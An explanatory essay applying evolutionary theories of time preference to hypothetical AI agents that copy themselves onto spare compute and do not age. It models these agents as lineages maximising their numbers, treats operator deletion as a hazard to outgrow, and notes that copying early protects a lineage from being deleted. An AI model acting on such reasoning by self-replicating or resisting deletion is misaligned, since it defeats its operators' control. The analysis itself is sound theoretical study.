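# Time preference under natural selection in AI agents that copy themselves and do not age

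## What does it mean for natural selection to set a discount rate?

Time preference is the tendency to value something less because it comes later. Economists mostly take a person's time preference as given, but since around 1930 a few biologists and economists have tried to explain it by asking which time preference leaves the most descendants. Their models are about animals and people, who grow old, die, and usually have to mix their genes with a partner's to reproduce. Software agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) need not do any of this. An agent that could copy itself onto any spare computer would reproduce easily and exactly, and it is not obvious what the models predict for it.

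Suppose an agent controls a block of compute, meaning processors and the power to run them. It can start one copy of itself on the block today, or rent the block out for four weeks and use the proceeds to start three copies then. A copy started today can make more copies during those four weeks. If agents of this kind double in number every two weeks, and the copy multiplies at the same rate, there will be four copies by the end, so starting today produces more copies than waiting. If they double only every four weeks, there will be two, so waiting produces more.

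The number of later copies that exactly makes up for a four-week delay depends on how fast the population grows. It is four if the population doubles every two weeks and two if it doubles every four weeks. Natural selection sets a discount rate in the sense that agents who will wait for fewer copies than this break-even number, or who insist on more, leave fewer descendants than agents who require exactly that number.

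A discount rate is the rate at which an agent values something less for arriving later. *Values in Time Discounting* gives the usual formal version, in which the present has a weight of 1 and later times have smaller and smaller weights, all above zero. The discount rate is how fast the weight shrinks. If four copies in four weeks are worth one copy today, the weight falls to a quarter over four weeks, which is a continuous rate of about 1.39 per four weeks (the natural logarithm of 4). Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, reduce a wide range of problems about when to wait to the rule that an agent should wait as long as the reward is growing faster than the discount rate. A reward that triples in four weeks grows at about 1.10 per four weeks, so it is worth waiting for if the discount rate is 0.69, the rate when one copy becomes two, but not if it is 1.39.

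A lineage is an agent together with all its copies, their copies, and so on. In these models, fitness is the long-run rate at which a lineage grows in numbers, and small differences in it compound. If two lineages start at equal size and one grows by 1 percent a month and the other by 2 percent, the faster one is about three times as large after ten years and more than ten times as large after twenty. The slower lineage's share of the population approaches zero, even though it keeps growing and nobody attacks it. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, state that only the types with the highest long-run growth rate survive.

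In 1994 the anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, turned this into a method for finding the rate. He looked for the terms of exchange between now and later that leave fitness unchanged. A gene that makes its bearer trade on those terms becomes neither more nor less common, so once evolution reaches equilibrium, people should be indifferent to such a trade. Rogers was writing about human parents and children, so applying his test to programs that copy themselves is an extrapolation, though the block of compute seems to fit it well enough.

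Natural selection can set a creature's discount rate without the creature calculating it. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, state that people do not calculate the reproductive consequences of each decision. Evolution gave them tastes for food, shelter and status that guide their decisions instead. By the same reasoning, an agent that copied itself early because of a quirk in its training would spread just as fast as one that did so because it had calculated the growth rates. The selected rate also differs from the discount factor in reinforcement learning, the method of training an agent by reward. Engineers choose that factor, mostly for computational convenience according to Tannira and Bettencourt, and competition between agents plays no part in setting it.

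### Three things called patience

Writers on this subject use "patience" for at least three quantities, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from mixing them up.

Pure time preference means discounting a final outcome only because it comes later, and not because of risk, growth or returns on investment. For example, an agent's only goal might be for a finished catalogue of the stars in some galaxy to exist. It has no other use for the catalogue, and it can choose to have it in 2040 or in 2060 with equal certainty. The agent has some pure time preference if it would give up anything to get the earlier date, and none otherwise.

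The resource discount rate is the rate at which an agent will trade compute or money now for more of it later. An agent that would not give up 100 processor-hours today for 108 next year, but would for 112, has a resource discount rate of around 10 percent a year. The agent may have this rate because it can earn 10 percent by using the hours, or because it expects someone to delete it, even if it has no preference for getting things early.

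The share of income an agent saves is poor evidence of how patient it is, because saving also depends on the available returns. An agent that earns 1,000 processor-hours a month and puts 900 of them into hardware and new copies is saving 90 percent, but even a fairly impatient agent may save that much if the returns are very high. An agent with nothing worth investing in will save little, however patient it is.

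Economists know this problem from studying people. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed three decades of measurements and found that the implied discount rates varied enormously between studies. They urged their colleagues to separate time preference from the other reasons people discount. The vocabulary still varies from paper to paper. Robson and colleagues call the sum of population growth and mortality the "pure" rate of time preference. In their model, parents discount offspring, who go on to reproduce, so the rate is not pure in the sense of the star catalogue.

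The distinction matters because a lineage can have zero pure time preference and still demand a very high return before it delays copying. Suppose a lineage cares only about how many of its members are running at some distant date, and values a given number equally whether that date is five or fifty years away. Agents around it are doubling every two weeks. If one of its members is offered three copies in four weeks instead of one copy today, it should refuse, because a copy made today would become four by then, and anything less would leave the lineage smaller at the final count. The member refuses only because waiting would lose four weeks of doubling, though someone who saw only its copying would conclude that it was very impatient.

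*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990), the paper that restarted the economics of the subject, contains the same combination. It found that selected agents act as if they maximise an undiscounted sum of the per-person wellbeing of present and future generations, which means zero pure time preference between generations. Yet the discount rate in the model equals the long-run population growth rate, as *Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) explains. The two are consistent because a growing family divides its inheritance among more people, so its savings must grow as fast as the family does just to keep each member as well off as before. The agents also follow what economists call the golden rule, the saving rate that gives the highest level of consumption every generation can sustain, so the model contains all three senses of patience, with a different value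 for each.

Tannira and Bettencourt point out that the rate at which governments discount future consumption similarly differs from the pure rate of time preference. The government rate also allows for growth in consumption, since an extra unit is worth less to people who already have more.

### Where the idea came from

The comparison between breeding and lending goes back to the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, who traced the basic idea to Malthus. In *The Actuarial Treatment of Official Birth Records*, a *Eugenics Review* article, Fisher (1927) considered two occupations whose members could each expect 1.5 sons. The occupation that had its sons sooner would grow faster, so early sons count for more than late ones in a growing group and for less in a shrinking one.

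Fisher's 1930 book, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, explicitly compares a child's birth to the loan of a life, and the child's own offspring to repayments spread over the years that follow. *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* (Collins, 2013) reproduces the passage. The interest rate that makes the expected repayments worth exactly as much as the loan is the growth rate of the population. Fisher used this rate to calculate reproductive value, an individual's expected contribution to the population of the distant future. In the 1927 article he put its peak for men at about age 20, after the dangers of childhood and before the years for fathering children have begun to run out.

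Fisher's loan analogy fits a copied agent fairly well. The loan is the compute the copy uses, which could have gone elsewhere, and the repayment is the copies it makes. His case of a shrinking population also applies, although he was writing only about fathers and sons. If owners were steadily switching off hardware and the number of running agents was falling, a copy made later could be worth more to its lineage than one made now, and the discount rate would be negative.

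Fisher noticed that even in thinly settled countries, population growth rates were lower than interest rates. He also remarked that negative interest rates were, as far as he knew, unheard of in commerce. Economists then did little with the idea for over half a century. Gordon Getty published on it in 1989 and Hansson and Stuart in 1990, and Rogers extended the analysis from choices between generations to choices within a single life. Robson and his co-authors later derived what is now the standard result, that creatures shaped by natural selection discount future offspring at the population growth rate plus the mortality rate.

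The simplest version of the theory still underpredicts human impatience by a wide margin. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates of people's discount rates as high as 12 to 20 percent a year. But mortality among hunter-gatherers ran from about 1 percent a year for ten-year-olds to 4 percent for sixty-year-olds, and average population growth over two million years must have been close to zero. Much of the later literature is an attempt to close this gap. The gap is a reason for caution about any number the theory yields for software, although software would lack some of the complications that make people hard to model, such as sex and ageing.

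### Two candidate answers

One possibility is that copied agents should discount at the population growth rate, r, which is the proportional increase in the number of running agents per unit of time. This is Fisher's interest rate, before any addition for the chance of deletion, and it could be very high in a boom.

The other candidate is extreme patience, a discount rate at or near zero. The economist Robin Hanson, who later described an economy of software copies of human brains, was an early advocate. In *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing-list post, Hanson (1997) interpreted a 1992 paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley on competition among investors as showing that asexual reproduction selects for maximal patience. He expected the long horizon of asexual reproduction to win out as people found ways other than sex to pass on information. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argued that descendants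 of either kind, biological or artificial, would eventually know directly that they valued having more descendants. He set aside as a detail whether descendants at different dates get the same weight, but the discount rate depends on those weights.

Hanson's argument is about where competition eventually leads, and in *Long Views Are Coming* he concedes that almost all the behaviour it has produced so far, including that of machine learning systems, is short-term. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he considers the strongest evidence of this to be that financial returns have long stayed well above growth rates, when a truly patient organisation would have saved heavily and bought up future influence cheaply. High returns can also be a reward for bearing risk, so this evidence is weaker than he suggests.

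The two candidates conflict less than they seem to. A lineage can be extremely patient about final outcomes and still discount copies at r, like the one that refused three copies in four weeks. If the number of running agents stops growing, r is zero and, ignoring deletion, the two candidates are equal. When they differ, the difference depends on a few assumptions.

Rogers's discount rate for humans includes a term of about 2 percent a year because a child carries only half of a parent's genes. This term vanishes when offspring are exact copies of their parents. The people in Rogers's model also prefer earlier benefits partly because their reproductive value falls as they get older, a reason that does not apply to a program that does not age.

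*Directionality theory and mortality patterns across the primate lineage* notes that using growth rate as a measure of fitness assumes effectively unlimited resources and an effectively infinite population. Neither assumption holds in a data centre, where compute may be scarce. Hansson and Stuart implicitly assume that savers can keep what they save and hand it on, as *Consumption and fitness* observes. An agent has much less reason to build reserves if its operator or rivals can seize them. Risk can affect agents independently, as when one server fails, or all together, as when every copy has the same flaw. Robson and Samuelson show that shared risk to survival can push the selected discount rate above the growth rate plus the mortality rate.

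Finally, offspring have to inherit their parents' patience. Robson and colleagues make what they call the stark assumption that each pattern of choice comes from a particular genetic type, which offspring inherit. An exact copy of a program meets that condition about as well as anything could. But if a developer replaces a whole population of agents with a newly trained model, the old lineages end, and any patience they had evolved is lost unless the new model's training carries it over.

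## Why do the standard models arrive at population growth plus mortality?

Robson and colleagues show where growth plus mortality comes from using a creature with only two chances to reproduce. It reproduces asexually, and its offspring behave exactly as it does. It is certain to reach age one, survives to age two with probability p, and then dies. It has a fixed stock of resources, i, to turn into offspring, and it spends x at age one and the rest, i − x, at age two. Spending x produces u(x) offspring, and each extra unit spent at the same age adds fewer offspring than the last.

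A gene in this model is a rule for choosing x, and the gene whose carriers multiply fastest takes over. Whatever mix of ages a population starts with, it settles into growing by a constant factor λ every period, so a λ of 1.2 means growth of 20 percent. Parents aged two come from an earlier generation than parents aged one. That generation was smaller by the factor λ, and only a fraction p of it is still alive. The growth factor is therefore

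λ = u(x) + p·u(i − x)/λ

or, after multiplying through by λ, λ² = λu(x) + pu(i − x). At the best possible x, moving a little of the resources from one age to the other leaves λ unchanged. Differentiating the equation and setting the change in λ to zero gives

u′(x) = p·u′(i − x)/λ

where u′ is the number of extra offspring from one more unit of resources. The winning creature acts as if an offspring at age two is worth only p/λ of an offspring at age one. In continuous terms its discount rate is ln λ − ln p. The first part, ln λ, is the population growth rate, and −ln p is the mortality rate.

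Suppose the creature has 100 units of resources, spending x units at one age produces 0.096√x offspring, and the chance of reaching age two is 90 percent. Carriers of the winning gene spend 64 units at age one and 36 at age two, and they multiply by 1.2 every period. Their discount factor for offspring at age two is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. With a gene for discounting by mortality alone, carriers would use a factor of 0.9, spend about 55 units at age one and 45 at age two, and grow by 19.7 percent a period. Their numbers would fall by half relative to those of the winning gene's carriers in about 240 periods. Carriers of a gene for spending everything at age one would decline by 4 percent a period.

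Economists have long accepted the chance of dying as a reason to discount. The growth term is newer, and it would remain even if survival were certain. As with the agents choosing when to copy themselves, an early birth has more time to multiply, so if the population grows by a factor of λ each period, one offspring now is worth as much as λ offspring next period. Rogers explains the same effect through a gene's share of the population. A growing population will be larger later, so a later birth adds less to that share.

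### Births at every age

Most creatures can reproduce at more than two ages. The Euler–Lotka equation, a standard tool of population biology, covers all of them:

∫ e^(−ra) l(a) m(a) da = 1

The integral runs over every age a from birth onwards. Here l(a) is the chance that a newborn survives to age a, m(a) is the rate at which a living individual of that age has offspring, and r is the population growth rate.

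The equation comes from counting births. Suppose a population growing at rate r has 1,000 births this year. Parents now aged a were born a years ago, when there were 1,000 × e^(−ra) births a year. A fraction l(a) of those newborns are still alive, and each has offspring at rate m(a). The offspring of parents of all ages must add up to this year's 1,000 births, and dividing both sides by 1,000 gives the equation.

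A birth at age a therefore has a weight of e^(−ra) times the chance of surviving to a. These weights determine how selection trades early births against late ones. If a mutant gives up some births at 20 for more births at 30 and its weighted total rises above 1, only a higher r can bring the total back to 1, so the mutant's lineage grows faster. If the total stays at 1, the lineage grows at the same rate as before. With a constant mortality rate μ, the chance of surviving to age a is e^(−μa), so the weight is e^(−(r + μ)a), which falls with age at the rate r + μ.

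The r in the weights is the growth rate of the winning type, which depends on the very choices that the weights are meant to explain. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, acknowledge that the formula is therefore a poor way to find the best choice, since one would need to know that choice first. The formula still describes the best choice once selection has reached it. At the winner's growth rate, every inferior pattern of births has a weighted total below 1.

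If a population grows by 5 percent a year and 2 percent of its members die each year, the discount rate is 7 percent.

| Delay | Effect of growth | Chance the parent is alive | Weight of a birth | Births needed to match one now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 5 years | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.42 |
| 10 years | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 2.01 |
| 20 years | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 4.06 |

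A parent who delays reproducing for ten years must have about twice as many offspring to make up for it. Robson and Samuelson describe the delay as falling behind. While the parent waits, the number of everyone else's descendants grows by 5 percent a year, and the parent has a 2 percent chance each year of dying before reproducing.

Higher mortality also lowers population growth, however, so it changes the sum of the two less than it might seem to. Robson and Robalino give an example based on the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, in which a woman has about a 0.15 chance each year of having a daughter from age 15 to 45. If nobody died before 45, the population would grow by about 5.5 percent a year, and the discount rate would also be 5.5 percent. If mortality were instead 2 percent a year at every age, with the same birth rates, growth would fall to 3.5 percent and the sum would still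 be 5.5 percent. Robson and Samuelson note that, in general, a change in the death rate has no effect on the discount rate in this model, because growth changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

A safer life does not always make a creature more patient. If deaths become rarer at all ages and nothing else changes, the population grows faster and the discount rate stays the same. Safety lowers the discount rate if something else, such as a food shortage, holds population growth down. It can also lower the rate if it changes the chance of death more at some ages than at others.

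### How long to wait

Tannira and Bettencourt's rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate. They apply it to the age at which an organism should start reproducing. An organism that matures later is often larger and can have more offspring each year. It should delay maturity as long as another year of growth would raise its future birth rate by a larger proportion than r + μ.

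Suppose the birth rate after maturity is proportional to the age at maturity. Waiting another year to mature then raises the birth rate by about a fifth at age five, but only by about a tenth at age ten. Waiting stops being worthwhile at a little over 14 years (1/0.07) if the discount rate is 7 percent, and at about seven years if it is 14 percent.

Tannira and Bettencourt also let young and adult organisms die at different rates. The rate that matters for the delay is then population growth, r, plus juvenile mortality. Adult mortality affects this rate only through r, because the organism does not face it while it waits.

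They conclude that higher mortality shifts reproduction to younger ages, but the Ache example shows that this depends on what happens to population growth. Their appendix proves that lowering mortality equally at all ages raises the growth rate r by exactly the same amount. A uniform rise in mortality would likewise lower r and leave the best age at maturity unchanged. It brings maturity forward only if growth does not fall by the same amount, as when the population has already stopped growing.

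The rule also explains why, in their model of a human-like population, a given percentage increase in fertility adds most to fitness at about age 26.4, although fecundity peaks at 27.2. Between those ages fecundity is still rising, but more slowly than the discount rate, so the later births are worth less in total even though there are slightly more of them.

### From offspring to resources

The discount rate r + μ applies to trading offspring now against offspring later. People more often trade food or money, and the rate that selection favors for such resources can be quite different.

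Hansson and Stuart studied saving from one generation to the next and derived a rate of r alone. According to Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, each individual in the model lives for a single period and invests in its offspring, and selection favours the behaviour that makes the population grow fastest. Because no parent survives into a second period, the model has no separate term for the risk of dying while waiting.

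Hansson and Stuart use population growth in several European countries since 1500 to estimate the implied discount rate at between zero and a few percent a year. Collins points out that relying on such recent growth assumes that time preference can evolve within a few centuries. It would also imply that selection has been making people less patient as populations have grown faster. Actual saving does not fit the model very well either. Collins notes that Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires, though some Asian countries come closer.

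Chu and colleagues ask instead how an organism should trade energy at different points in its life. An adult can use energy to have offspring or to stay alive, so its selected rate of time preference depends on survival, population growth and how much energy a birth takes at each age. A child cannot have offspring, but extra food helps its body grow. Its selected rate depends on the return from that growth, not on fertility or the population growth rate.

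Chu and colleagues do not discuss software, but their reasoning suggests that an agent would not always trade present compute for future compute at the rate r + μ. An agent that could not yet copy itself, but could use its compute to acquire more, would be in much the same position as the child. It would trade at the rate its holdings could grow, even if agents elsewhere were multiplying much faster or slower.

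### The prediction for humans

For humans, the growth term is close to zero. A band of 100 people growing by just 0.1 percent a year would number nearly 50 billion after 20,000 years, and human ancestors have been around for far longer than that. The model therefore predicts a discount rate of 1 to 4 percent a year, almost all of it from hunter-gatherer mortality.

Using growth rates from living hunter-gatherers raises the predicted discount rate, but not enough to make the prediction accurate. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* compares archaeological estimates with those from peoples anthropologists have studied directly. The direct estimates tend to be orders of magnitude higher, perhaps because the end of warfare and the arrival of Western medicine reduced mortality. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis* gives a growth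 rate of 1.38 percent a year for the Hadza but only 0.17 percent for the !Kung. Even if people evolved under growth as fast as the Hadza's, the predicted discount rate would be only about 2.4 to 5.4 percent.

Measured discount rates are much higher than these models predict, perhaps even higher than the 12 to 20 percent a year that Robson and Samuelson cite. In *Individual Discount Rates*, Havranek, Matoušek and Irsova pooled results from laboratory and field experiments and estimated an average of 33 percent a year, after correcting for researchers' apparent tendency to publish unintuitive results less often. Tannira and Bettencourt report that discount rates predicted from mortality alone are ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals.

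Part of the gap may come from the measurements. Robson and Robalino doubt that the high rates found in experiments are credible outside the laboratory, and suggest that these rates may partly reflect the difficulty of thinking the choices through. Their account closes most of the gap, but only by setting these rates aside and adding to the model rare catastrophes that killed many people at once. They think the theory can then reach about 5 percent, which they consider enough to cover most estimates that do not come from experiments.

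The experiments also measure how people choose between sums of money, while r + μ applies to offspring. Tannira and Bettencourt show that an observer cannot tell a person who discounts quickly from one who expects the reward to grow slowly, unless the observer measures discounting and expected growth separately. Someone who is short of food, or who doubts that a promised payment will arrive in full, may take the smaller sum today without being impatient about anything else. Tannira and Bettencourt think such effects can be much larger than the effect of mortality, at least over short delays.

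Natural selection could shape a discount rate in hunter-gatherers because they made many decisions about timing, even though they had few ways to save or borrow and most food spoiled quickly. They made long investments in children, who depended on food from others until they were about 20. They also had to choose between having another child soon and waiting. Chu and colleagues point out that births close together endangered the health of both the mother and the previous child.

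Sexual reproduction, Rogers's explanation for the gap, adds too little to close it, and Robson and colleagues find that sex may even make people more patient. Their own model better explains how patience varies with age. Young adults can expect to have more resources later, when an extra unit given to their offspring will do less good, so they should be more impatient than r + μ implies. Older adults expect to have less, so they should be more patient than that. Robson and colleagues report that this pattern roughly matches how people behave. Because the model allows discount rates below r + μ, r + μ is not a safe minimum for the human rate, even though most measured rates are above it.

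The model is better at predicting the direction of differences between species. Birds generally face fewer predators than ground-dwelling mammals of the same size. They invest more in maintaining their bodies, and often both parents help raise the young, as expected of animals with a lower discount rate. Differences between human populations might provide a sharper test. Robson and Robalino note that a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries found Swedes to be among the most patient and Egyptians to be impatient. If long-run growth was near zero everywhere, the model predicts that Egypt had higher mortality and fertility than Sweden in the past. They ask whether this was the case but lack the historical data to answer.

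The mathematics is correct despite this gap. Selection does favour discounting offspring at r + μ if birth and death rates are fixed, risks strike individuals independently and offspring inherit their parents' behaviour. But the human evidence suggests that real choices depend heavily on things the simple model leaves out. The model is therefore more useful for working out what would raise or lower a discount rate than for predicting its size. If a population of software agents were growing by 50 percent a year, the model would give good reason to expect them to be reluctant to delay copying, but it would be weak evidence that their measured discount rate for money or compute would be 50 percent.

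Software agents would allow a fairer test of these models than humans do. Nobody recorded the births, deaths and decisions of the people in whom human time preferences evolved, so researchers compare the death rates of foragers with choices that people make about money today. The operator of a population of agents could log every copy, deletion and decision to wait, then compare the predicted discount rate with the choices of the same agents.

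## What changes when agents copy themselves exactly and do not age?

As in the Ache example, lower mortality does not change the discount rate as long as the population can grow freely. So never being deleted does not make an agent more patient, even though it will still be running when the reward arrives.

If agents each make new copies at a rate of 0.10 a day and face a deletion hazard of 0.04 a day, their number grows at 0.06 a day. Adding the hazard back gives a discount rate of 0.10 a day. If deletion stops, growth rises to 0.10 a day and the hazard falls to zero, so the discount rate stays the same. These models come from economists and biologists who were not writing about software, so every such calculation for agents is an extrapolation.

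Robson and Samuelson derive the cancellation from an equation for a single quantity, Φ, which is the growth factor of the population divided by the survival rate. Φ is also the number of births next period that would make up for one lost birth now. If an individual has x₁ offspring at age one, x₂ at age two and so on, then

Φ = x₁ + x₂/Φ + x₃/Φ² + …

The survival rate does not appear on the right-hand side, so Φ depends only on the number of offspring at each age. An agent that makes 0.1 copies a day at every age has a Φ of 1.1, whether its chance of surviving each day is 96 percent or 100 percent.

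For an agent that does not age, natural selection therefore favors a discount rate equal to its copying rate, regardless of how long it can expect to run. An agent that makes a copy every ten days on average discounts at 10 percent a day, and one that makes a copy every ten years discounts at 10 percent a year.

A long life is also worth nothing in this model unless the agent keeps copying. Robson and Samuelson drop individuals from their equations after their last reproductive age, because survival beyond that age makes the population larger without making it grow faster. They note that selection would favour a mutation that gave up all life after that age for a very small increase in births.

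The risk of deletion adds to an agent's discount rate only if deletion also cancels whatever the agent was waiting for. A woman who dies cannot have the children she postponed, but another copy could easily take over a deleted agent's claim. Suppose an agent can start one copy today or two copies in ten days, and that each agent copies itself at a rate of 0.10 a day and is deleted at a rate of 0.04 a day. A copy started today will have become 1.82 agents by day ten, on average. If the later offer lapses when the agent is deleted, the agent has only a 67 percent chance of collecting it, so waiting yields an average of 1.34 copies and the agent should start one copy today. If any member of the lineage can collect, waiting yields two copies and the agent should wait. The lineage then discounts only at its growth rate, which is 0.10 minus 0.04, or 0.06 a day.

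When agents are no longer deleted, a lineage that shares its claims in this way becomes less patient. Its growth rate rises to 0.10 a day, so a copy started today becomes 2.72 agents in ten days. The agent should now choose that copy over two copies in ten days, though it would have accepted the two before.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers's paper, use a similar arrangement in an example about parents who save for their children. A market divides the savings of children who die among those who survive, so the risk that a child will die before the savings mature does not affect the parents' decision.

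### Agents that do not age

In these models, an individual ages if its mortality rises or its reproduction falls as it gets older. A program that has run for a year may be just as able to copy itself, and just as likely to run for another day, as it was at the start. If so, its reproductive value does not change with age, and a year-old agent and a copy it made this morning can expect to contribute equally to the population of the distant future.

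Human reproductive value changes a great deal with age, and much of the theory concerns how this affects patience. Rogers calculated that a 20-year-old woman should discount a benefit to her survival at about 6 percent a year over the next five years, but at less than 1 percent a year between the ages of 35 and 40. From age 20 to 40, the benefit loses nearly half its value. He attributed all the age effects he found to the decline of fertility with age.

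In *Augmented discounting*, Sozou and Seymour (2003) model selection as shaping fertility and mortality as well as patience. According to Chu and colleagues' summary, discount rates should rise at older ages because fertility falls faster and faster while mortality increases.

In Chu and colleagues' own model, the discount rate follows a U-shape with age. A child's rate, which depends on the return from growth, starts high and falls as the child approaches full size. An adult's rate eventually rises again because mortality increases with age and the energy needed for a birth rises faster. Robson and Samuelson expect a similar shape because young children and old people are the most likely to die. Both groups expect help from relatives to flatten the curve.

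The U-shaped relation between age and discount rate would disappear for an agent that starts with all of its parent's abilities and never declines. It has no childhood in which extra compute would make it grow, and it needs the same resources to make a copy at any age, so its discount rate on copies stays at r + μ. If a new copy had to spend its first weeks learning a client's systems, it would still have something like a childhood, and the left half of the U would remain.

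The compute needed to make a copy could still change over time. If it fell by 1 percent every day, compute saved for later would make more copies, and an agent that discounts copies at 10 percent a day would accept a return of about 9 percent a day on compute. But this would affect old and new agents alike.

The human evidence on age is mixed. Tannira and Bettencourt cite a meta-analysis that found a U-shaped relationship between age and discounting. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, asked 596 people aged 20 to 80 to choose between hypothetical rewards of up to $30,000. From age 35 onwards, older people discounted delayed rewards less. This fits Rogers's prediction that young adults are the least patient better than it fits theories in which patience declines again in old age. The dispute matters little for software,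 because all of these patterns depend on bodies that grow and wear out.

Agents in a fast-growing population might begin to age, however. Chu and colleagues report Sozou and Seymour's argument that ageing results partly from discounting the future, because a creature that puts early reproduction ahead of later survival will tend to decline.

The same could happen to software. If agents copy at 0.10 a day, most are very young, and only about 1 in 400 is more than 60 days old. A fault that stopped every agent at 60 days would lower the growth rate by only about 0.00025 a day. Lineages with the fault would take more than seven years to halve relative to lineages without it. If the fault also made copying half a percent faster, perhaps because the agent skipped some maintenance, selection would favour it. So it is safer to assume that agents do not age because of how people build and run them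 than to assume that competition would keep them from ageing.

### Exact copies

Rogers attributed the long-run human discount rate almost entirely to sexual reproduction. He considered a mother who gives up some consumption now so that her daughter can have more in about 29 years, when the daughter will be as old as the mother is today. The daughter will then have the same reproductive value as her mother has now. If she is also equally rich, a little extra consumption will benefit her as much as it would benefit her mother now.

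Two differences remain. The daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, and the population may have grown in the meantime, which makes any one person a smaller part of it. For the mother's genes to break even, the daughter's benefit must be twice as large as the mother's sacrifice, and larger still if the population has grown. The interest rate at which this happens is

i = (ln 2)/T + r

where T is the length of a generation. With no population growth and a T of 28.9 years, a figure from Taiwan in 1906, the rate is 2.4 percent a year. Rogers rounds it to about 2 percent and considers this close to long-term real interest rates.

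For an exact copy, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so only r is left. Rogers explains that his result differs from Hansson and Stuart's because they assumed that parents and offspring are genetically identical. He considered that assumption unrealistic for people, but it is realistic for software.

The term that exact copying removes would have been large, because it applies once per generation and software generations could be short. Among agents that copy at 0.10 a day, a parent is ten days old on average when it makes a copy. If each new agent inherited only half of its traits from that parent, the term would add ln 2 every ten days, or about 7 percent a day. Developers could restore part of the term by blending two parent models to make each new agent.

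Robson and Szentes support Rogers's general approach but reject the figure of 2 percent because mothers have children at different ages. A 20-year-old who saves for her newborn daughter must wait 20 years for the daughter to reach her mother's current age, which by Rogers's reasoning requires an interest rate of 3.5 percent. A 30-year-old must wait 30 years, which requires 2.3 percent. A single market rate cannot satisfy both, and Rogers's formula does not hold for a mother who finds the rate too low and transfers nothing. Robson and Szentes construct an example in which parents save for their children, but never in the way Rogers's calculation requires.

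They also object that Rogers ignores the chance that the daughter dies before the money arrives, and that his measure of reproductive value treats all daughters as identical. A daughter who inherits more has better prospects, and in their example, parents who followed Rogers's measure would save too little.

The objection about inheritance also applies to software. Two agents with identical code can have very different compute budgets, and the one with more compute will probably leave more descendants. Exact copying removes the factor of one-half for relatedness, but some copies can still be more valuable to the lineage than others.

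Robson and colleagues question even the direction of the effect, suggesting that sex may well increase patience. In their model, each parent divides its resources between its own survival and that of its newborns. A sexual parent passes a given rare gene to only half of its newborns on average, so it keeps more for itself than an asexual parent does. Newborns then survive worse, but adults survive better, which makes waiting more worthwhile. If sex does increase patience, creatures that copied themselves exactly would be less patient than sexual ones in otherwise similar circumstances.

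A more basic problem with using Rogers's result to predict anything about software is that the result depends on ageing. Robson and Szentes explain that a mother may gain by saving for her daughter because the daughter will have more of her reproductive life left when the savings mature. Rogers gives the example of a 50-year-old woman who can have no more children but whose daughter can. If the mother stayed as fertile as before, she would do better to keep the savings, since she carries all of her own genes and her daughter carries only half of them. Rogers's formula contains no ln 2 for someone who saves for herself. Even software that reproduced sexually would therefore lack the term if it did not age and could expect to survive.

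Rogers's model weakens the case for expecting exact copying to produce extreme patience. Hanson expected asexual reproduction to select for maximal patience, but in Rogers's model exact copying can remove at most ln 2 per generation from the discount rate, which still includes the growth rate.

### Improving before copying

An agent that can copy itself with few resources still has to choose between copying itself now and becoming more capable first. Animals face a similar choice about when to start reproducing. Selection favors waiting as long as their later birth rate grows faster than the population growth rate, r, plus juvenile mortality.

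The rule carries over most directly if every new copy has to make the improvement for itself. For example, each agent might have to learn a different client's systems before it could earn the compute to make copies. Suppose its later copying rate is proportional to the number of days it spends learning, and the population grows at 0.06 a day. If operators delete learners at a rate of 0.04 a day, an agent should learn for ten days and then start copying. If operators delete no learners and growth stays the same, it should learn for about 17 days.

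Tannira and Bettencourt also consider an organism that can divide its energy between growing and reproducing. If the number of offspring is proportional to the energy spent on them, the organism should put everything into growth until the return on further growth falls to r + μ, then put everything into reproduction. If each extra unit of energy produces fewer offspring than the last, it should do some of both.

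By the same rule, an agent with a discount rate of 10 percent a day should spend all its compute improving itself as long as that compute returns more than 10 percent a day. When copying takes fewer resources, the growth rate rises, so agents switch to copying sooner. Agents that need very few resources to copy themselves should spend little time on anything their copies would have to learn again.

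An improvement is much more valuable when copies inherit it. A large animal's young are born small and have to grow, but a copy of a well-trained agent is well trained from the start. Suppose ten days of work would raise an agent's copying rate from 0.10 to 0.11 a day, and nobody deletes any agents. A lineage that does the work before making any copies at first falls behind one that skips the work and starts copying at once, but it catches up on day 110 and is ahead from then on. If growth could continue forever, any inherited improvement in the growth rate would be worth any finite delay.

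But by day 110, each of the two lineages would be about 60,000 times its original size. The available compute might well run out before then, and the lineage that did not stop to improve itself could already be using most of it.

A lineage can avoid nearly all of this delay by improving and copying at the same time. If it has 1,000 agents, one can do the ten days of work while the other 999 keep copying. After ten days the lineage is less than 0.1 percent smaller than if all 1,000 had kept copying, and it can install the improvement in every agent. Improving before copying makes the most sense when the lineage cannot update its copies later, perhaps because they run on other people's machines, or when a flaw in the first version could do lasting damage.

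### Losing a copy and losing a lineage

Making a few copies early also protects a lineage from bad luck. Suppose each agent copies itself at a rate of 0.10 a day and operators delete it, independently of the others, at a rate of 0.04 a day. A lineage that starts with one agent then has a 40 percent chance of dying out, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for a lineage that starts with ten.

Once a lineage is well established, losing one copy reduces its fitness only slightly. Tannira and Bettencourt show that a death affects fitness in proportion to the reproductive value lost with the individual. When an agent that does not age is deleted, the lineage loses the reproductive value of one new copy, and it can make another.

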